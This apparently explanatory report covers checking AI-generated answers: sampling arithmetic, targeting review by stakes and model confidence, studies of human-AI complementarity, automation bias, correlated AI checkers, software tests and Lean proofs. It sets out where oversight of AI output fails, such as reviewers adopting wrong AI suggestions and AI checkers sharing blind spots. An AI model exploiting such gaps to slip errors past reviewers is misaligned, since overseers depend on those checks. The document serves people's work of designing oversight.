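- *p* is the probability, before the check, that the text is reliable.
- *q* is the probability that an unreliable text passes.

A text passes if every checked claim is sound, so a reliable text always passes. An unreliable one passes if the reviewer happens to pick only sound claims:

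*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*, and the top of the fraction counts the choices that avoid every false claim. Bayes' rule then gives

predictive value of a pass = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

The numerator is the chance that a text is reliable and passes, and the denominator is the chance that a text passes, reliable or not.

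If a reviewer checks five randomly chosen claims in a text of 40, two of which are false, the text passes when all five are true. The probability of this is *q* = 38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36, or about 0.76. If the text was equally likely to be reliable or unreliable beforehand (*p* = 0.5), a pass raises confidence that it is reliable only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76), or about 57%. Using the text then makes sense only if the harm from an unreliable text is less than about 1.3 times the benefit from a reliable one.

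Real reviewers also miss errors in the claims they check. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each error, the bad text passes about 88% of the time, and a pass raises confidence to about 53%. If the same reviewer checked all 40 claims, the bad text would pass 25% of the time, and a pass would raise confidence to 80%.

The next table keeps two false claims, even prior odds and perfect checking, and varies the length. The last column shows how many claims a reviewer must check to reach a predictive value of at least 0.8.

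| Claims in the text | Bad texts that pass five checks | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 |

Keeping the value at 0.8 requires checking half of the claims at every length. Each false claim then has about a 50% chance of being missed, so both are missed about 25% of the time.

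Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on texts they assembled from FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims labeled by whether text and tables support them. With five checks per text and two false claims in each flawed text, increasing the length from 10 to 80 claims cut the predictive value from 0.82 to 0.53. The share of all texts that passed rose from 61% to 94%, which a manager could easily mistake for better quality. When a fifth of the claims in flawed texts were false at every length, the predictive value fell only to 0.76. Long texts with very few errors are therefore the hardest to judge, and a good AI model probably writes texts like these.

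The close match between formula and experiment mainly confirms the arithmetic, because the labels stood in for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. The texts were sets of separate claims, whereas in a real report one wrong figure can make several later claims wrong, which makes the problem easier to detect. The model also treats all claims as equally important, although a wrong total in a budget matters more than a wrong date in its introduction.

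Keeping *p* at 50% for every length probably overstates the quality of long texts. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 90% of 10-claim texts contain no error, but only 45% of 80-claim texts do.

### Asking for shorter answers

Bańka and Chudziak recommend either checking more claims in longer texts or limiting how long texts can be. A limit is easier for an operator with a fixed number of reviewers because it requires only an instruction to the AI. It also removes the advantage of padding a text that will get a fixed number of checks.

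Limiting the number of claims in an answer saves checking only if readers didn't need the claims left out. Splitting an 80-claim report into eight parts of 10 claims, with five checks on each, still takes 40 checks. A strict limit can also make the AI leave out a warning or an exception, and a reviewer may find a missing sentence harder to notice than a wrong one. Limits therefore suit answers with a lot of background and repetition better than a list of drug interactions.

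### Checking where mistakes cost most

A check saves more when a missed error costs more. Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors. If 10% of cooking answers are wrong and each error costs $20, a check saves $1 on average. If 2% of tax answers are wrong and each error costs $2,000, a check saves $20. It is therefore better to check the tax answer, even though it is less likely to be wrong. Dodge, as quoted by NIST, similarly advised in 1942 inspecting more where a characteristic matters more and less where earlier inspections have gone well.

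An operator can often judge the stakes without reading the answer, from the topic, the sum of money involved or the person who will receive the answer. Polished writing doesn't affect any of these. But somebody has to decide in advance which categories to check, and a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking question will fall outside them.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by the risk of an error, times how easily a reviewer could fix it, times its impact, divided by the cost of the review. They tested this formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about as many wrong answers as the formula did, but a simple rule could use the evidence to correct about 102 of the errors the formula selected, compared with 43 of those selected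 by risk alone.

Despite that gain, more severity-weighted error remained in the answers nobody reviewed, because the formula ranked wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, above overstated claims. Park and colleagues also gave no credit for simply rejecting a bad answer, which is the purpose of most approval queues. Such a queue should probably rank answers by risk and stakes, ignoring how easy they are to fix.

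### Checking where the model is unsure

Many AI models can state how confident they are in an answer. Their confidence is an imperfect guide to errors, but it can still direct reviewers to a better part of the queue. Suppose the model marks 200 of the site's 2,000 answers as uncertain, and 50 of those are wrong. Reading a tenth of the answers then covers half of the errors. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for what remains:

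error rate among unread answers = *e* × (1 − share of errors covered) / (1 − share of answers checked)

Here the rate among the unread answers is 5% × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 2.8%. Checking the same number of answers at random would leave that rate at 5%.

But the checks on uncertain answers give a misleading picture of the whole batch. If an operator finds that 25% of the uncertain answers are wrong and applies that rate to all 2,000, they would expect 500 errors, five times the true number. If they assume instead that all the errors are in the uncertain group, they would count only 50, half the true number.

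*Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*, a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, describes hospital pathologists who re-examined nearly 7,500 random cases and found errors in 2.6%. They then re-examined 380 cases from five difficult specialties and found errors in 13.2%. The second method found five times as many errors per case, but 13.2% would have been far too high an estimate for the laboratory as a whole. Choosing the cases with the highest stakes creates the same problem. Ang (2013), in *Audit Sampling*, warns financial auditors that if they test every sale above S$10,000, they learn nothing they can project onto the smaller ones.

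The remedy is to keep some random checks in every group and weight each group's results by its size. In the example, 25% × 0.1 + 2.8% × 0.9 gives the correct 5%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 8,000 exam questions. When they divided 200 checks among the confidence groups in proportion to group size, their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. When they gave every group the same number of checks, it was typically off by 4.6 points. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so an operator who finds grouping too complicated can skip it with little loss of precision.

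Random checks also show when the targeting has stopped working. In 2002, the IRS's most recent measurement of taxpayers' compliance was for 1988 returns. According to GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002), the IRS worried that it had become worse at choosing which returns to audit, and it planned to review 49,000 randomly selected ones. An AI supplier can change its model several times a year, so confidence scores may go out of date much faster. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that the sample of unflagged cases include the kinds where the flagging is likely to fail.

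Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn this mixture into an automatic rule. Reviewers check every answer below a confidence cut-off and a random share of those above it. If that share is 5%, each error they find above the cut-off stands for 20. Such an error raises the cut-off a lot, so reviewers check more answers, while an error found below it lowers it slightly. If the operator lets 10% of errors go unchecked, one error found above the cut-off raises it as much as 170 errors found below would lower it.

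They prove that the share of errors nobody checks settles at the chosen level, as long as errors keep turning up regularly. This holds however poor the confidence scores are, though poor scores mean more checking. The operator can also adjust the cut-off once a week instead of after every answer. In tests on safety screening, interview coding and data labelling, the results were mostly close to the target, though a few were slightly above it. But the proof assumes a reviewer who never misses an error. If reviewers caught only half of the errors they looked at, a 10% target would let 55% of errors through, because reviewers would also miss half of the 90% they checked.

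### Reading everything in a few classes

An operator who wants to promise that a person has read every answer of a certain kind can't rely on sampling, but can review them all if there are few enough. *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995) describes a department where a second pathologist read every diagnostic biopsy before the report went out. Over six months, these biopsies made up 2,694 cases, or 55% of the department's work, so full review of an important class can mean reviewing most of the work.

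Reviewing every answer in a chosen class is a simple rule that doesn't rely on confidence scores. It works best when the class is narrow and easy to recognise, such as refunds above a certain sum or changes to a program's login code. Reviewers can still miss errors: if 10 of 200 answers are wrong and they catch half, five wrong answers get through.

### A plan for 500 checks a week

The site can combine these methods. Suppose 200 of its 2,000 weekly answers are on high-stakes subjects, where an error costs $1,000. An error on any other subject costs $100. Checking an answer costs $5 and catches half the errors. The volunteers read all the high-stakes answers, all 200 uncertain answers on other subjects, and a random 100 of the rest.

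| Class | Answers | Wrong | Checks | Errors caught | Average saving per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High stakes | 200 | 10 | 200 | 5 | $25.00 |
| Uncertain | 200 | 50 | 200 | 25 | $12.50 |
| The rest | 1,600 | 40 | 100 | about 1 | $1.25 |

Under the plan, the volunteers catch about 31 errors a week and avoid about $7,600 in losses. If they spread the same 500 checks at random over all the answers, they would catch 12 or 13 and avoid about $2,400.

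The 100 random checks are meant to warn the operator if the other 1,600 answers get worse. They don't catch enough errors to be worthwhile otherwise. Checking the other answers individually would become worthwhile only if their error rate reached 10%, four times the present rate. The operator could borrow a rule from acceptance sampling and investigate whenever the volunteers find four or more errors in the 100. At the present error rate, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. If the rate rose to 10%, the rule would detect the change in about 74% of weeks.

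To estimate the error rate for the whole site, the operator should correct each class's error rate for the catch rate and then weight it by the class's size, which gives 5%. Dividing the errors found by the 500 checks and correcting for the catch rate would overstate the rate at 12.5%.

Long answers need more checking time. If checking one claim takes a minute, a ten-minute check covers an answer with 10 claims, and an answer with 40 claims takes as long as four checks. Twenty such answers in the high-stakes class would need 60 extra checks, more than half of the volunteers' spare capacity. The operator could ask the AI to keep high-stakes answers to about 10 claims where the subject allows it.

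About 69 wrong answers still get through each week. The five in the high-stakes class cost $5,000, while the 39 or so among the rest cost about $3,900. If more volunteers join, a second reading of the high-stakes answers would save $12.50 per check, ten times as much as reading more of the rest. This assumes that the second reader doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

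## Handing part of the check to AI and to automatic tests

Under the plan for 500 checks a week, about 69 wrong answers still get through. A site that can't find more volunteers could have an AI check some of the answers or help the volunteers check them. Researchers call this scalable oversight, which means using AI to extend human judgement to more or harder work than people could check unaided. It depends largely on complementarity, where people and AI make different mistakes, so their combined judgement could be more accurate than either alone.

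Suppose an AI checker catches 70 of 100 wrong answers and a volunteer catches 50. If the AI also caught all 50 of those, adding the volunteer catches no more errors. If those 50 include half of the 30 that the AI missed, the two together catch 85. Two large studies from 2026 measured how often people are right where AI is wrong.

### How much people could add

For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. They gave the questions to GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. Several people answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer. On the 952 questions in the final comparison, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

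People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored roughly 78%. The researchers tried several rules for choosing between them. One of the two best rules used the people's answer only when they were confident and the AI wasn't. It scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone. That difference is about four questions out of 952, far too few to rule out luck.

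Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, repeated the exercise with tasks closer to the supervision of AI, such as recognising an unsafe plan or a deceptive reply. Their 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The raters and Anthropic's Sonnet model did about equally well, but often on different items:

| | People right | People wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
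| AI right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| AI wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items and the people on 62.5%. A perfect chooser would have reached 78.0%.

Some of the 12.7% must be luck. A plan is either safe or unsafe, so a person who guesses is right half the time, and a perfect chooser gets credit for every lucky guess. The researchers also picked tasks that the models they screened got wrong at least 30% of the time, because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. If the AI is right 95% of the time, people can correct it on at most 5% of the answers. The raters in both studies were mostly members of the public, though, and specialists might correct more.

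### What happens when people see the AI's answer first

The obvious way to combine human and AI checking is to show the reviewer the AI's answers. Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. They shuffled the order and hid the model's confidence so that raters wouldn't simply take the first one. The figures below convert their percentages to counts per 1,000 items.

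| Items | People right without help | People right with suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. People who saw suggestions agreed with the model more often, which helped when it was right but nearly halved the share of its errors that they corrected.

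In a second method, Google's Gemini split each task into smaller parts and passed the uncertain ones to the rater. Overall accuracy rose by two points, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen an improvement. On one set of tasks, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, which left the raters little to do except review.

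These comparisons are observational, as Shi and colleagues state, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop. In particular, on some factual questions the model they scored could search the web, but the version that helped the raters could not. Still, the raters seem to have adopted wrong suggestions. On a set of deceptive replies, when Sonnet's leading candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate picked the right one, whereas choosing at random would have found it at least a third of the time.

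Xu and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem on the questions where their model was least confident. Seeing two suggested answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Suggestions sometimes saved people work, for instance by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis to check, but on tedious tasks people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut.

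This drawback is more serious when a missed error can do harm. Shi and colleagues' raters recognised 89.7% of a set of unsafe plans without help and 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates, so they missed about 19 in 100 instead of 10.

Asking reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's might preserve more of their corrections. In Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos, experts who had scored a video first rarely moved towards a wrong AI score. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach on answers that the AI gets confidently wrong. The approach saves no reading time, though, because reviewers have to do the whole check before they see the AI's verdict.

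### Why it is hard to choose between the two answers

An operator could instead collect the person's and the model's judgements separately and use a rule to choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested this on 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with a model. Even with the rule that did best on the test items in each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources for every item.

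The AI's stated confidence doesn't reliably identify its errors. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than guessing.

A rough calculation suggests that having people check only the items flagged by confidence scores would raise accuracy slightly. Suppose the scores flag a fifth of the items, and Sonnet is right on only half of those. If people do as well on Sonnet's right and wrong answers there as they did overall (76.3% and 36.7%), they get 56.5% of the flagged items right, 6.5 points more than Sonnet. Since only a fifth of the items are flagged, overall accuracy rises by 1.3 points, a tenth of what a perfect chooser would gain. With suggestions, people get 52.1% of the flagged items right, and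 the overall gain shrinks to 0.4 points.

The rule also fails when the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because nobody reads that answer unless a random check includes it.

### Where AI help has raised accuracy

Fact-checking gives the best result so far. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built an AI that searched the web to fact-check individual sentences from Google Gemini's answers. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence. If 62% or fewer agreed, people decided instead.

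| Who decided | Sentences judged correctly |
| --- | --- |
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people on the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence on the uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

The last arrangement made about 29% fewer mistakes than the AI alone, and people read only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. It worked because the AI's confidence helped identify sentences on which people were more accurate than the AI. On those 280 sentences, unaided people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on a new batch.

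Seeing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led people to trust it too much. Seeing search results and quotations alone helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The quotations presumably saved people from having to search but left them to decide what the evidence showed.

As the raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. An operator who adopts such a tool after a successful trial should repeat the trial with experienced reviewers a few months later.

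AI critics, which point out flaws in another model's work, have also produced measurable gains. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code, and it found more than paid human reviewers did. Teams of a person and the critic reported fewer nonexistent problems than the critic did alone. But as Jain and colleagues note, adding a person did not raise performance above the AI's own, and the person helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

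Current models find flaws in mature software that people have read for decades, as they did when Anthropic scanned curl. AI review can also outperform hurried people on a narrow task. In Claude Code, for example, a classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. But someone still has to assess each finding, and at curl the maintainers did that work.

In debate, a more ambitious form of help, two AI models argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than they do picks a winner. A false claim should be easier to expose when an opponent is trying to refute it. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a long story and quote from it, but the judges could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question.

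Comparing debate with a judge who has only the question favors debate, because that judge has almost nothing to go on. Jain and colleagues interpret the wider evidence as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. This is often true in an approval step, since the reviewer hasn't read everything the answer is based on. But a debate can't reveal a fact that neither model knows, and listening to one takes time. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues still described the experimental evidence for debate and similar methods as limited.

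### Why ten AI checkers may be worth fewer than two

An operator can cheaply add more AI checkers to catch errors that the first one misses. This would work very well if the checkers missed errors independently. If each missed 30 of 100 wrong answers, two checkers would both miss about nine, and three would all miss about three.

In Shi and colleagues' data, the mistakes of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means the two err independently and 1 means they always err together. The correlation between people's mistakes and a model's was 0.41. With these correlations, a second AI would miss about 22 of the 100 errors in the example, and an equally good person would miss about 18. By the formula for correlated votes, ten AI checkers with a correlation of 0.60 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above 1.7.

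The correlations come from answering hard questions rather than checking answers, so the exact figures won't apply to a review queue, though their direction probably will. Sonnet and Gemini come from rival companies, so ten copies of one model would presumably share even more of their mistakes. A checker built on the same model as the writer also has to catch the errors that it tends to make itself.

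Agreement between AI checkers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can miss the same errors. An operator can measure this overlap by running every checker on the same planted errors and counting how many of the first checker's misses the second one catches. Adding a mediocre checker that catches different errors may help more than adding an excellent one that catches the same errors.

### Judging work that has no answer key

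The studies so far used questions with known answers. Reviewers also have to judge whether a proposal is worth pursuing, and it is uncertain what counts as a good check of that judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers in groups of four then scored them individually, discussed disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among researchers who felt strongly about their scores. The final test keeps 92 pairs with a clear gap between the two proposals, and researchers agree on these an estimated 77% of the time.

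The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, and almost all the other models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Newer models still don't reliably match the researchers' choices. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

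Fable 5 matched 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it matched only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues suggest that in such cases models give too much weight to how closely each proposal fits the question.

The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Still, its results are a reason for operators not to assume that a better model is a better reviewer of everything. Models that solve open problems in mathematics can still be bad at judging work whose quality nobody can compute.

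### Software tests and source lookups

An automatic test avoids the problem of shared opinions. A software test, for example, gives a program an input and compares the output with what somebody expected. It takes a fraction of a second, gives the same result every time, and works equally well on code from a confident author or a beginner.

A test checks only the cases it contains. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so even a million tests cover almost none of them. Passing many random tests shows that failures are rare among inputs of that kind, by the same rule that applies to a random sample of answers, but it doesn't show what happens on an unusual input that matters. This is why silent defects passed the supplied tests in the coding-agent study.

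A wrong test is worse than no test. Suppose a shop gives a discount to anyone who has been a member for more than a year. An AI takes this to mean anyone who joined in an earlier calendar year, and writes both the code and the tests on that basis. Someone who joined in December gets the discount in January, and every test passes. The reviewer could find the mistake by reading the code, but it would be quicker to read the tests and check that each expected result is what the shop wants. This only works if the tests include the December case.

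A program can also search a library catalogue for each citation in a report. If three of 40 citations don't turn up, a person needs to look at only those three to find out whether the AI invented them or misspelled a title. This makes invented references quick to find, but the lookup doesn't show whether the other 37 sources support the claims attached to them. For that, an AI can pull out the relevant passage, as Jain and colleagues' tool does, so the reader only has to compare that short passage with the claim.

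Automatic checks also change which errors reach the reviewers. In an invented example, a batch has 100 errors, of which 60 are easy to catch and 40 are hard. Reviewers catch 42 of the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones, so 50 get through. If tests remove all the easy errors first, the reviewers still catch 8 hard ones, and only 32 get through. The reviewers' catch rate falls from 50% to 20%, although they work just as carefully. An operator who adds automatic tests should therefore measure the catch rate again, using planted errors that pass those tests.

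Outside software development, fixed code can do the calculations instead of checking the AI's. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had an AI system carry out social science studies on four datasets. In one version, the AI controlled every stage. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72% of the first version's 100 runs and 16% of the second's. A smaller experiment suggested that the fixed code and the human decisions each contributed to the reduction.

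The other 84% weren't necessarily sound. In 35% of the runs in the second version, the study still lacked a credible way to establish cause and effect, and no calculation can supply one. A person could also stop a flawed study before publication, so the arrangement worked partly by preventing bad papers rather than producing good ones. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how much time people spent on their decisions.

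### What a proof checker settles

Formal proof goes further than testing because it covers every case. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof as code for a program such as Lean, introduced in 2013. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier steps and the rules of logic. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check every result they build on.

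It doesn't matter how long or ugly the AI's proof itself is. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that a small core program called the kernel checks every step, and that other programs can check the steps again. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean's developers published an account of such a bug in August 2026. A second, independent checker makes it much less likely that a false proof will be accepted.

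The largest public trial of this kind of checking came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about formal mathematics. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

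OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after releasing 722 manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. Readers can easily miss a wrong sign, but a proof that depends on one won't pass in Lean. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 papers that needed repairs within days, which they call normal for research at this level.

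Of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, three had been withdrawn, which is less than 1%. This is a lower limit on the error rate, because readers had had only a day to look for errors.

### What a person must still read

Lean proves the statement in the code, but a person has to check whether it matches the statement in the paper. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The code in the example uses Lean's natural numbers instead, which include zero. This makes the statement in the code false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

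That mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are dangerous. If an author mistakenly required *a* to be more than 0 and less than 1, no whole number would qualify. The theorem would then be true simply because it covered no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The code can also prove a true statement that is weaker than the paper's claim. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw only the label "checked in Lean" would believe that Lean had checked the conjecture itself.

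For many theorems, an expert can compare the two statements in minutes. Others rest on definitions that aren't yet in Lean's main library, which human experts have checked. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 extra lines just to state.

An extreme case is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries. The original proof filled about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines. About 5,600 lines of the code behind the theorem's statement contain the definitions that matter. Assuming one minute per line, a person could read those lines in 93 hours, but reading the whole proof would take about 360 working years.

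The Xena post reports that its author hadn't met anybody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through. If the list left out a group or defined one wrongly, the classification would probably be false and so have no proof. This is a good argument for a theorem with such a precise answer, but it would not reveal a statement that is too weak.

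Somebody also has to run the check. An operator who accepts a label saying that a proof or a set of tests passed, without running it, is trusting the label. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory on it. He couldn't confirm that the code compiled until Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

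### What each kind of help leaves for the reader

Formal proof reduces what people have to read the most, but few answers on an ordinary site make a claim that could be stated as a theorem. A site for programmers can run the code in an answer and check its links before a volunteer opens it, so the volunteer can spend their time on what those checks don't cover.

| Help | Work it removes | Work it leaves |
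| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested answers | Coming up with an answer | Noticing a wrong suggestion, which becomes harder |
| Evidence without a verdict | Searching for sources and passages | Deciding what the evidence shows |
| AI verdicts, with people on uncertain cases | Reading most of the answers | Judging the uncertain ones, and sampling the confident ones for errors |
| AI critics and code review | Searching for likely flaws | Rejecting false alarms and looking for flaws the AI missed |
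| Debate | Finding the arguments on each side | Deciding between them, including when both sides are wrong |
| Source lookups | Finding out whether a source exists | Checking that it supports the claim |
| Software tests | Trying the cases in the tests | Checking that the expected results are the ones people want, and thinking of missing cases |
| Formal proof | Following every step of the argument | Checking that the statement and its definitions say what the author meant |
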